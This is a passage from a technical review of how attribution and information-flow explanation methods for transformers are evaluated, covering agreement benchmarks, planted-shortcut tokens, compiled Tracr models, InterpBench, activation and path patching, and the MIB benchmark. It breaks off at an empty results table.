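Two other measures gave mostly similar results. The first is how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belongs to the subject. On the smaller Llama model, this happened in 88 percent of cases for AttnLRP and 69 percent for both ALTI-Logit and LRP. The second is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. By this measure, LRP narrowly beat ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models. The highest share for any method and model was 0.41, so most of the positive relevance always fell on other words.

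A fourth measure, per-token accuracy, is misleading. It counts a subject token as correct if its score is positive, and any other token as correct if its score is zero or negative. The simple gradient is always positive, so it gets every non-subject token wrong and scores 0.041 on BERT. A useless method that gave every token a negative score would get 0.959. Arras and colleagues also conclude that the measure's assumption about signs is unsuitable.

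### Choices that changed the ranking

AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention weights, and LRP does not. This step raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.28 and 0.14 on the two Llama models and by 0.07 and 0.06 on the BERT models, but lowered it by 0.07 and 0.10 on GPT-2. The test checks only the final ranking of words, not how relevance reached them, so it can't show whether attention-pattern effects matter more in Llama. Numerical precision had almost no effect.

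A labelling error had a larger effect than many of the differences between methods. When Ferrando and colleagues evaluated ALTI-Logit in 2023, they treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 in the later evaluation by Arras and colleagues, who attribute the gap to this error. This gap is twice as large as ALTI-Logit's lead over LRP on the same model.

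The new dataset may also have problems. According to its description, every sentence has one to four attractors between the subject and the verb. Yet in all five examples shown for Llama, the subject is the token directly before the verb, so no attractor separates them. A method that favoured the last token would rank the subject first in these sentences. Comparing the methods with random scores can't reveal this, so the test also needs baselines that rank tokens by position.

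### Planting the evidence

Researchers can be more certain about what a model uses if they train it to depend on a word that they have chosen. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with short film-review sentences, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20 percent with copies of existing texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and let these tokens determine the labels. They used three rules:

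- **Single token:** token A means class 0 and token B means class 1.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** A and B both appear, and whichever comes first determines the class.

To check that the models had learned the rules, they then tested them on new texts that all contained the inserted tokens. Models trained on the enlarged datasets classified at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50 percent. The labels didn't depend on the original wording, so no model could do better than chance without using the inserted tokens. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers this protocol important because it provides controlled evidence of what a model relies on, which human labels alone cannot provide.

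The table gives each method's precision on the short film-review sentences. Precision is the share of the inserted tokens that the method ranked first for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the other rules.

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Recurrent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
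| Gradient times embedding | Recurrent | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times embedding | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | Recurrent | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | Recurrent | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but usually found only one of two inserted tokens on the recurrent network. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding worked well on the recurrent network but badly on BERT. A method that scored perfectly on one rule could still do poorly on another. On long reviews, the precision of gradient times embedding on the recurrent network fell from 1.00 with a single token to 0.35 with a token in context.

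Details that papers often leave out had similarly large effects. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered precision on the single-token rule from 0.99 to about 0.4. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, using padding instead of the mask token as the baseline lowered precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. All of these results come from one training run per setting, so small differences may be noise, but these effects are far too large to dismiss.

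Bastings and colleagues did not test flow methods. Their results matter here because researchers often use gradients as the reference for flow scores, and gradient methods that look similar can differ greatly in quality on the same model.

The check on what the models learned is strongest for a single token. For the token-in-context rule, every test text contained the third token, so a model that ignored it and used only A and B would have been right every time. Some training texts contained one of the tokens without the other, which discouraged this shortcut, but researchers would need to test the model on such texts too to rule it out. Without that test, a precision of 0.5 could mean that a method missed a token the model used, or that it correctly left out a token the model ignored.

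Even when accuracy is near-perfect, the rest of the text can still affect the model's output. Suppose the inserted token adds 10 to the logit for a positive review and "terrible" subtracts 2. The model will answer "positive" whenever the token appears, but "terrible" still lowers its confidence. The protocol allows for this by checking only the top of the ranking. Bastings and colleagues found very similar results when the inserted tokens contradicted the text's original label.

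Invented tokens are unusual as well as important, so a method might rank them highly because they are rare or have unusual embeddings. To help separate the effect of importance from that of unusualness, researchers could insert an equally unusual token that has no effect on the label and check that it ranks low.

### Does the kind of evidence matter?

A method that finds the subject of a verb may be poor at finding the facts behind an answer. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) tested this by comparing gradient length with gradient times embedding on three 7-billion-parameter decoders.

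One test used agreement sentences from BLiMP, which are grammatical but often strange, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." Another used more natural agreement sentences that the models generated, at least 100 per model. The last used sentences in which a model correctly named the protagonist of a book, with the words of the title as evidence.

The table shows how much of the preceding text a reader following the explanation's ranking would have to read before reaching the first piece of evidence. Lower values are better.

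| Model | Method | BLiMP agreement | Model-written agreement | Book protagonists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gradient length | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 | Gradient times embedding | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | Random order | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | Gradient length | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Mistral | Gradient times embedding | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | Random order | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
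| OLMo | Gradient length | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| OLMo | Gradient times embedding | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| OLMo | Random order | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Serrano concludes that a different kind of evidence changes which method to recommend, but strange sentences don't. Gradient length was the better choice for agreement on Llama 2 and Mistral, while neither method beat random order on book protagonists. The conclusion about strange sentences is less secure for Llama 2, where gradient length's lead shrank from 0.19 on BLiMP to 0.01 on the model's own sentences.

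The book test also differed from the agreement test in what the methods explained, not just in the kind of evidence. For agreement, they explained why the model preferred one verb form to the other, while for books they explained the probability of one name without comparing it to another. In a sentence like "The main character of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz is Dorothy", the title determines which name is correct, but "main character" helps the model predict that a name comes next. A method that ranked "main character" first would do badly on the test even if its ranking were faithful. Asking why the model chose "Dorothy" over the protagonist of another book would make the tests more comparable.

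The protagonist sentences were also longer, and Mistral's set contained only 38. Serrano tested the shorter and longer halves of each set separately. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the recommendations for protagonist sentences still differed from those for agreement.

### What the task requires and what the model uses

High accuracy on an agreement task shows that the model has the information it needs, but not that all of it came from the labelled cue word. For example, the BLiMP sentence "Many teenagers were helping" should continue with "themselves", and "many", "teenagers" and "were" all indicate a plural. If a model relies mainly on "were", a faithful explanation would rank "were" first, but a test that accepted only "teenagers" would count this as an error. Serrano avoids this problem by accepting any word that reveals the number, including some quantifiers and earlier verbs.

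Attractors can also affect a model that answers correctly. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes how language models do worse on agreement when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb, which may mean that they rely on narrower patterns instead of a general rule. Attractors that cause errors in some sentences probably weaken the model's preference for the correct verb in many others without changing its answer.

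In an example from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the subject was "pictures" and "hat" was an attractor. Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99, so an explanation that left out "pictures" would clearly be wrong. But an explanation that also highlighted "hat" might be right if "hat" made the model more likely to choose a singular verb.

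Using only correct predictions makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out the mistakes that developers often most want to understand. When a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", researchers can't use grammar to determine which word caused the error.

### Swapping the cue word

Swapping a singular word for its plural can show whether the model uses the word's number, without damaging the text. Researchers change "key" to "keys" and measure the change in the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes a simple version that compares the inputs "The author" and "The authors". This isolates the effect of the subject's number, but the inputs contain almost no other words that an explanation could highlight by mistake.

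Swapping the attractor as well makes the test more informative. Suppose a model gives these results:

| Text | Logit of "is" minus logit of "are" |
|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | +6 |
| The key to the cabinets | +3 |
| The keys to the cabinet | −3 |
| The keys to the cabinets | −5 |

The model prefers the correct verb every time. In "The key to the cabinets", changing "key" to "keys" lowers the preference for "is" by 8, so the model uses the subject's number. Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" raises it by 3, so the attractor also affects the preference. An explanation that gave all its score to "key" would do perfectly on a cue-word test but would omit the attractor's effect. An unsigned explanation with scores proportional to the two effects would give "key" a share of only 0.73.

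A swap such as replacing "key" with "keys" tests only the word's number, whereas many flow methods estimate how much of the word's whole content moved. If several words in a sentence have the same number, swapping one makes it conflict with the others and may understate that word's importance. Researchers can avoid this by using templates with a single cue to the verb's number and varying the attractors' number independently of the subject's. If every attractor had the opposite number to the subject, a model trained on the sentences could learn to choose the verb by reversing the attractor's number.

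Swapping a word also doesn't show how its information reached the verb. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on templates of this kind, each from different random weights. In three of them, blocking a single attention connection from the subject to the verb position reduced accuracy to about 50 percent. In a fourth, blocking the same connection did not reduce accuracy that far, because some of the information travelled through the other layer. An explanation that ranked the subject first would do equally well on a cue-word test for all four models, even though they did not all use the same route.

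## Can synthetic tasks and constructed models supply the true flow?

To check whether an explanation correctly traces how information flows through a model, researchers need a model whose flow they already know. They can try to get one by writing an algorithm that solves a task and records which earlier tokens each step needs, compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights, or training a transformer to carry out a prescribed circuit. Compiled models give the most certain ground truth but are the least like real language models. Even when they fully understand a model, researchers must first decide what counts as flow.

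### When a token only directs attention

Suppose a two-layer model reads A B A and has to output B, the token that followed the first A. In layer 1, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that token as a tag in a separate part of its vector. (The first position has no predecessor, so it attends to itself, and we assume the model rules it out as a match.) The vector at B then holds B's own content and the tag A. In layer 2, the query at the last position matches that tag, so that position attends only to B. The value matrix copies B's own content without the tag, and the model outputs B.

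After rollout's averaging with the identity matrix, the layer-2 row for the last position is (0, 0.5, 0.5). It therefore combines half of the layer-1 row for B with half of the layer-1 row for the last position:

$$0.5 \times (0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + 0.5 \times (0,\; 0.5,\; 0.5) = (0.25,\; 0.50,\; 0.25)$$

| Token | Rollout | Share of the content copied into the answer | Effect of blanking the token |
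|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | B loses its tag, so the match fails |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | There is no B to copy |
| Last A | 0.25 | 0 | The query no longer matches the tag |

If "flow" means content that reaches the answer along the value path, all of it comes from B and none from the first A. If it includes attention-pattern effects, all three tokens are necessary. Replacing both As with C would still give the answer B, so the model relies on the match between the two tokens, not on their identity.

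Rollout gives the first A 0.25, which fits neither definition. This is the share that would arrive if layer 2 copied the whole vector at B, including the tag, but rollout would give the same value whether or not layer 2 copied the tag. Half of B's 0.50 is also misleading, because it comes from the tag that layer 1 wrote at the last position, which the model doesn't use for its answer.

DecompX would handle this case correctly under the value-path definition. It carries the first A's part separately, and the layer-2 value matrix reduces that part to zero. That zero would be a serious error under a blank-out test. A description of the "true flow" must therefore specify whether it includes attention-pattern effects.

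### Reference maps from a solver

*Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttentionSpan, a suite of five tasks. For each problem, a solver program writes out the answer step by step and marks the earlier tokens it needs for each new one. These marks form a reference attention map, a grid of ones and zeros with a row for each output token. The suite splits the problems into single characters because a token containing several digits would make it unclear which digit the solver needed.

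Two of the tasks are less familiar than string reversal or arithmetic. In flip-flop language modelling, the model follows instructions to write, flip or ignore bits in numbered registers, then reports the bit in one of them. In value assignment, it replaces each letter of a string with the value given in a table. With the table B1 E0 D1 A1 C0, for example, ABBE becomes 1110.

Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three small decoders (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and Gemma 3 with 1 billion) on short problems, then tested them on longer ones. On new problems of the training length, the models got at least 86 percent of the answers completely right, except Qwen2.5, which got 56 percent on multiplication and 76 percent on value assignment. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the longer problems.

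| Task | Training length | Test length | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 1–10 characters | 11–50 | 53.8 | 21.8 | 6.0 |
| Addition | 1–4 digits | 5–10 | 1.6 | 44.8 | 2.6 |
| Multiplication | 1–3 digits | 4–6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flip-flop | 10 commands | 11–100 | 99.2 | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| Value assignment | 5 characters | 10–20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Many of the wrong answers contained mostly correct tokens. Llama 3.2, for example, predicted 65 percent of the individual tokens correctly on long additions. Spiegel and colleagues could therefore compare correct and incorrect tokens. They computed attention rollout for each predicted token and measured the percentage of the rollout score that fell on the tokens in the reference map.

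| Model | String reversal, correct | String reversal, errors | Value assignment, correct | Value assignment, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 4.55 | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.07 | 2.17 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.97 | 2.30 | 5.04 | 4.91 |

The share was lower for errors in every case, and Spiegel and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on value assignment, the differences of 0.07 and 0.13 points are barely larger than the stated margins. Length may account for part of the larger gaps, because longer strings probably cause more errors and also spread the rollout score over more tokens.

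This experiment uses rollout to measure flow, so it can't show whether rollout is faithful. Even for correct predictions, about 95 percent or more of the score fell on tokens that the solver did not need. The models may really have spread their attention this widely, or rollout may have assigned the flow to the wrong tokens. Rollout error is probably at least part of the explanation, since rollout favours early tokens in a decoder, and these prompts began with instructions and worked examples. Spiegel and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on this one method as a limitation.

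In their next experiment, which did not depend on rollout, they selected the attention heads that put the most weight on the reference tokens in short problems, then added a constant to those weights in long problems. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. This is good evidence that the selected heads can supply the right content when they attend to the right place, but weaker evidence about the route the models had been using. In string reversal, the reference token is the answer itself, so the intervention directs attention to the answer. Spiegel and colleagues also chose the number of heads that gave the largest improvement, and the added constant typically ranged from 0.3 to 2.0, although a normal attention weight can't exceed 1.

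A reference map specifies which tokens the solver needs at each step, but not which layers or heads are involved. Its ones and zeros also can't show how a token is used. Value assignment has the same structure as A B A, since the model must match a letter in the table and copy the digit beside it. A map that marked only the digit would omit the letter's effect on the attention pattern, and a map that marked both tokens wouldn't show which one was copied.

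### A correct answer by another route

The larger problem is that a trained model may not use the solver's algorithm. In A B A, for instance, a model could output B by always copying the second-to-last token. Testing it on A B C A would expose this shortcut, because the correct answer is still B but the second-to-last token is C.

Some alternative algorithms always give the right answer. Suppose the first column of the addition task, which writes the lowest digit first, is 7 + 5. The model writes 2 and has to carry 1 into the next column. It can find the carry by adding 7 and 5 again, or by comparing the written 2 with the 7, since the result is smaller than either digit only when the column overflows. In the first column, this comparison always gives the right carry, and it doesn't use the 5 again. A map based on repeated addition would mark the 5 as necessary for the carry, so a faithful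 explanation of a model that uses the comparison would appear incomplete. Because the comparison is always correct, testing accuracy on longer numbers could not reveal that the map was wrong for this model.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) found evidence of such differences in practice. In *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation*, they encoded algorithms directly in the parameters of graph attention networks and compared these with networks trained in the usual way. Even accurate trained networks failed to reproduce the encoded mechanisms. The size of this gap may not carry over to transformers, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's algorithm from its accuracy.

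Spiegel and colleagues similarly concede that a model can spread attention over irrelevant tokens and still run the algorithm reliably, provided those tokens barely alter the result. But they maintain that a model that doesn't attend to the relevant tokens can't be running the correct algorithm. That inference is sound for a token that every correct algorithm needs, such as the character to be copied in string reversal, but not for the 5 in the addition example.

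### Programs compiled into weights

Compiling removes this uncertainty by building the algorithm into the model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation compares two sets of values to determine which positions attend to which. An "aggregate" operation averages a quantity over the selected positions. The compiler turns selections into query and key matrices, aggregations into value and output matrices, and calculations at single positions into feed-forward blocks. The program therefore already separates the attention-pattern effect from the value path.

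Lindner and colleagues' main example computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. A feed-forward block first writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. One attention head then gives equal weight to all positions so far and averages these numbers. At the last position, the result is

$$\tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(1) = \tfrac12$$

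The attention weights depend only on position, so a token's identity can't change where the model attends. Along the value path, each "x" contributes ¼ and the other letters contribute nothing.

This model is simple enough that we can apply flow methods by hand. For these scores, we assume that the weights of the first attention layer, which the program doesn't use, are all zero, so its attention is uniform. Rollout gives the first "x", "a" and "c" about 0.16 each, because they all receive the same attention. It gives 0.41 to the last "x" and 0.10 to the marker that starts every input. The marker's score comes from the unused layer. The 2020 norm-based method, applied to the head that does the averaging, gives the correct result because the value vectors for "a" and "c" have length zero.

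A replacement test could score "a" differently depending on the replacement. Changing "a" to another letter leaves the output at ½, changing it to "x" raises the output to ¾, and deleting it gives ⅔. All three results are consistent with the known program.

Writing RASP programs takes a lot of work, which has limited the use of compiled models. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. A language model wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest. They checked each RASP program, before and after compiling it, against a separate Python program on 1,000 inputs. Most of the programs are short, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

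### Are compiled weights too unnatural?

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained models appear to store many features in overlapping directions. Tracr's models also have no layer normalisation. This is a serious omission for testing flow methods, because GlobEnc, ALTI and the 2021 norm-based method differ partly in how they treat normalisation, and a compiled model can't show which treatment is best.

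Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that a method could succeed on compiled models and still fail on trained ones. But they argue that failure on compiled models is informative, because any method that can interpret a trained transformer should also be able to interpret a compiled one. They therefore recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe compiled models as a minimum test, but add that some methods might rely on features that only real models have.

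AttnLRP shows why that caution is justified. It uses the derivative of the attention weights to credit the first A in A B A for directing attention. By default, Tracr multiplies the scores that enter the softmax by 100, so nearly all the weight goes to the selected position and would stay there even if the match were slightly weaker. The derivative is therefore almost zero, and AttnLRP would give the first A almost no credit even though blanking that token destroys the answer. AttnLRP might detect the same effect in a trained model with less extreme attention. Failure on a compiled model is therefore clear evidence against a method only if an artificial feature of the model didn't cause it.

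Making a compiled model more natural can also destroy the ground truth. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compressed the models' vectors into fewer dimensions. The model that calculates the share of "x" tokens performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. It appeared to represent each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for every possible position, so the original program no longer described the model exactly.

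### Models trained to follow a prescribed circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, answered the objection about unnatural weights by training new transformers while controlling which components do the work. They start from a known circuit, usually a Tracr program, and assign each of its parts to an attention head or feed-forward block in the new model. Training then uses pairs of inputs. Let $I(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the activation it would have on another input $s$. Two of the quantities that training minimises are

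$$L_{\text{circuit}} = \mathrm{Loss}\big(I(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; I(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

Here $M^H$ is the known model, $M^L$ is the new one, $\Pi(V^H)$ is the component assigned to the circuit part $V^H$, $V^L$ is a component outside the circuit, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. A third term rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

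For example, the program that computes the share of "x" gives ½ for $b$ = "x a c x" and ¼ for $s$ = "a a c x". Replacing the averaging head's output on $b$ with its output on $s$ should change the answer from ½ to ¼, while doing the same for an unused head should leave it at ½. An earlier training method didn't require that unused heads have no effect, and Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components in its models could still affect the answer.

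In the 17 of the benchmark's 86 models that Gupta and colleagues analysed most closely, swapping a component outside the circuit never changed more than 9 percent of the outputs and usually changed none. But setting such a component to zero sometimes changed many outputs, with a median of 75 percent across these components in one model. The strictness term allows this, because swapping a component that adds the same vector for every input has no effect, even if the rest of the model depends on that vector. A flow method based on vector length could give such a component a high score. This would be an error if "contribution" means carrying information about the input, but not if it means adding a vector.

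The evidence that the models are realistic is encouraging but limited. Gupta and colleagues show that the weights in one matrix are distributed much as they are in a normally trained model. They also ran ACDC, an automated search that removes connections with little effect on the output, and replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with their averages. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the resulting accuracies tracked those of normally trained models more closely than Tracr models' accuracies did. These results largely answer the complaint about sparse weights but don't address scale. Each model is tiny and carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

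Changing the models also changed how two methods compared. Earlier tests, some of them on Tracr models, had found ACDC about as good as subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the InterpBench models, possibly because training had continued until the circuits were perfect, and they suggest this may explain why some gradient-based methods did worse. Small gradients could also affect gradient attribution, so a poor result on these models might reflect how they were trained.

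### Component labels do not determine token scores

InterpBench specifies what a head or block must output but not how attention weights and value vectors produce that output. In the original program, each "x" carries the value 1 and every other letter carries 0. A trained head could instead give each "x" the value 0 and every other letter the value −1, with a constant of 1 added later. For "x a c x", this gives

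$$1 + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac14(0) = \tfrac12$$

Both models compute the same function and would pass the same swaps. In the original model, all the content comes from the two "x" tokens, while in the second it comes from "a" and "c". An evaluator who took token scores from the program would wrongly reject a faithful value-path explanation of the second model. The correct scores would have to come from the value vectors of the model under test.

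Many of the circuits are also unsuitable for studying flow between tokens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) labels the 163 circuit components in 84 of the InterpBench models, of which 120 are feed-forward blocks and only 43 are attention components. At least 41 of the 84 circuits therefore contain no attention component, so no information moves between tokens in them. A method could do well on these circuits by assigning everything to the current token.

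### Few direct tests of flow methods

A limited search found no studies that tested rollout, norm-based or decomposition methods on compiled models. Existing experiments on Tracr and InterpBench models mostly concern methods that search for circuits, as does MIB, a 2025 benchmark. Arras and colleagues named perturbation and grammatical tasks, but not compiled models, when they described how researchers evaluate attributions.

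This gap matters because the older methods are still in use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) proposes an attribution method for models that reason about images and text, and its seven baselines include rollout, AttnLRP and information flow routes. Another baseline, FlowTracer, also builds its flow network from attention averaged over heads.

Some failures can be predicted without a large experiment. A method that uses only attention weights must give the same scores to two models with identical attention, even if one copies the tag in A B A and the other doesn't. Failures are harder to predict for methods such as ALTI and DecompX, whose approximations concern normalisation and feed-forward blocks. Tracr's small models can test how a method treats feed-forward blocks, but testing how it treats normalisation requires constructed models that include it.

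## Can interventions inside the model check the route itself?

Of the tests in use, only interventions inside the model directly check a claim about the route information takes. They can show that an answer depends on a particular connection, which deleting a word or ranking a cue word can't do. But the results depend on what researchers replace the original signal with. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another component may have taken over when the connection was disturbed.

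Most of this work uses the indirect-object task, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2023, traced the circuit for it in GPT-2 small. Attention heads called name movers attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice, which steers the name movers away from "John". "Mary" therefore affects the prediction mainly through the value path, and the second "John" mainly through its effect on the attention pattern.

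GPT-2 detects the repetition by two routes. One runs directly from the first "John" to the second, and the other goes through "went", which stores a copy of the preceding word, as the B did in the A B A model.

### Cutting attention between two positions

The simplest intervention is to set the attention weight from one position to another to zero, in every head and often in every layer, and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. A large fall after cutting the connection from "Mary" to the last position suggests that something important normally travels directly between them. Cutting the connection between the two "John"s may have little effect, because information can still travel through "went".

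The result also depends on whether the cut is made before or after the softmax. Suppose a head at the last position gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6, "John" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Cutting "Mary" after the softmax removes the 0.6 and leaves the other weights unchanged, while cutting it before the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one again, so "John" rises to 0.75. The head then copies 2.5 times as much of "John", and the measured fall combines the loss of "Mary" with this gain.

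Within a single layer, cutting after the softmax is the same operation as Value Zeroing. Position $i$ receives $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from position $j$, and setting either factor to zero removes that term. The only difference is that Value Zeroing then measures the change in the layer's output vector, while the cutting test measures the change in the answer. If researchers used attention cutting to judge flow methods, Value Zeroing would have an advantage, much as GlobEnc did when the reference was a gradient's length.

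### Patching an activation or a single connection

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run of the model on a counterfactual input instead of using zero. For the indirect-object task, the counterfactual input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", where neither of the first two names is repeated. Researchers record the activations on this input, run the model on the original input again, and overwrite one activation with its recorded value. The model then recomputes all later activations, while earlier ones stay the same.

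The replacement can also go in the other direction. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects as follows, where $a$ is the original input, $a'$ the counterfactual, $M$ the patched component, and $Y$ the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_M = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE}_M = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

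The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the preference falls in the original run when $M$ is set to its counterfactual value. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how much the preference rises in the counterfactual run when $M$ is set to its original value. Researchers call the first procedure noising and the second denoising.

Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. If either of two heads is enough to produce a preference of 4, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the full 4. If the model needs both heads, noising one removes the full 4, while denoising one restores nothing. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so a claim about a route has to specify which is meant.

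Activation patching shows that a component matters but not where its output goes next. Path patching narrows the change to one connection. In a decoder, the input to a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so researchers can replace one term of this sum for $v$ alone:

$$a_v^{*} = a_v - a_u + a_u'$$

Here $a_v$ is the original input to $v$, $a_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, and $a_u'$ is that output on the counterfactual input. All other components still receive $a_u$. If $v$ is an attention head, researchers can patch its query, key and value inputs separately. Patching the value input tests the value path, and patching the query or key input tests the attention-pattern effect. In the indirect-object circuit, the signal that "John" is repeated should affect the output through the name movers' queries.

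| Test | What it replaces | What it holds fixed | What a large effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting attention (after the softmax) | The weight between two positions | Other weights in the first layer with a cut | Something important passes directly between the positions |
| Activation patching | One component's output, for all receivers | Everything computed before it | The component carries a relevant difference between the inputs |
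| Path patching | One component's output, for one receiver | The same output for all other receivers | The difference reaches the answer through this connection |

Even path patching doesn't isolate a complete path, because many paths from input to output can share the patched connection.

### How MIB turns patching into a score

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turns these interventions into a public benchmark for circuit-finding methods. The tasks include indirect-object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each task leaves out the models that cannot do it well enough.

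A method first scores every connection between the model's components. The evaluators then build circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring connections, keeping at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and finally 100 percent of them. All connections outside the circuit carry their counterfactual values. If $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the counterfactual's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

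$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. For example, if the full model has a preference of 4 and the empty circuit has none, a circuit with a preference of 3 scores 0.75 and one with a preference of 6 scores 1.5.

Two measures summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

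$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of connections kept. A high CPR is good, as is a low CMD. The circuit with a preference of 6 would raise the CPR and worsen the CMD, because its preference for the correct answer is stronger than the model's. This can happen when a method omits the components that oppose the answer. The evaluators encourage this omission for the CPR by keeping the connections with the highest signed scores, whereas for the CMD they keep those with the largest absolute scores. The CMD is therefore the better measure for an explanation of what the model computes.

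The scores of random circuits show how much the largest circuits dominate both measures. A random circuit typically recovers none of the model's performance until it includes almost the whole model, so $f$ is about 0 at 50 percent and 1 at 100 percent. Joining these points with a straight line gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the values that Mueller and colleagues report for random circuits in GPT-2. Circuits small enough to read, with up to 1 percent of the connections, account for only 1 percent of either area.

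### Information flow routes against attribution patching

MIB scores information flow routes, the method that traces strong edges back from the final vector, but not rollout, ALTI, DecompX or Value Zeroing. Its main competitors are forms of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from a gradient instead of running the model once per connection:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u \to v} = (a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

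Two variants average the gradient over several points between the original and the counterfactual. One takes these points between the two inputs' embeddings, and the other takes them between their internal activations.

The table gives the CMD for six of the eleven combinations of task and model. Its first column gives the AUROC for a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained, using the InterpBench procedure, to carry out a known indirect-object circuit. The AUROC is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random.

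| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen2.5 | Names, Gemma 2 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
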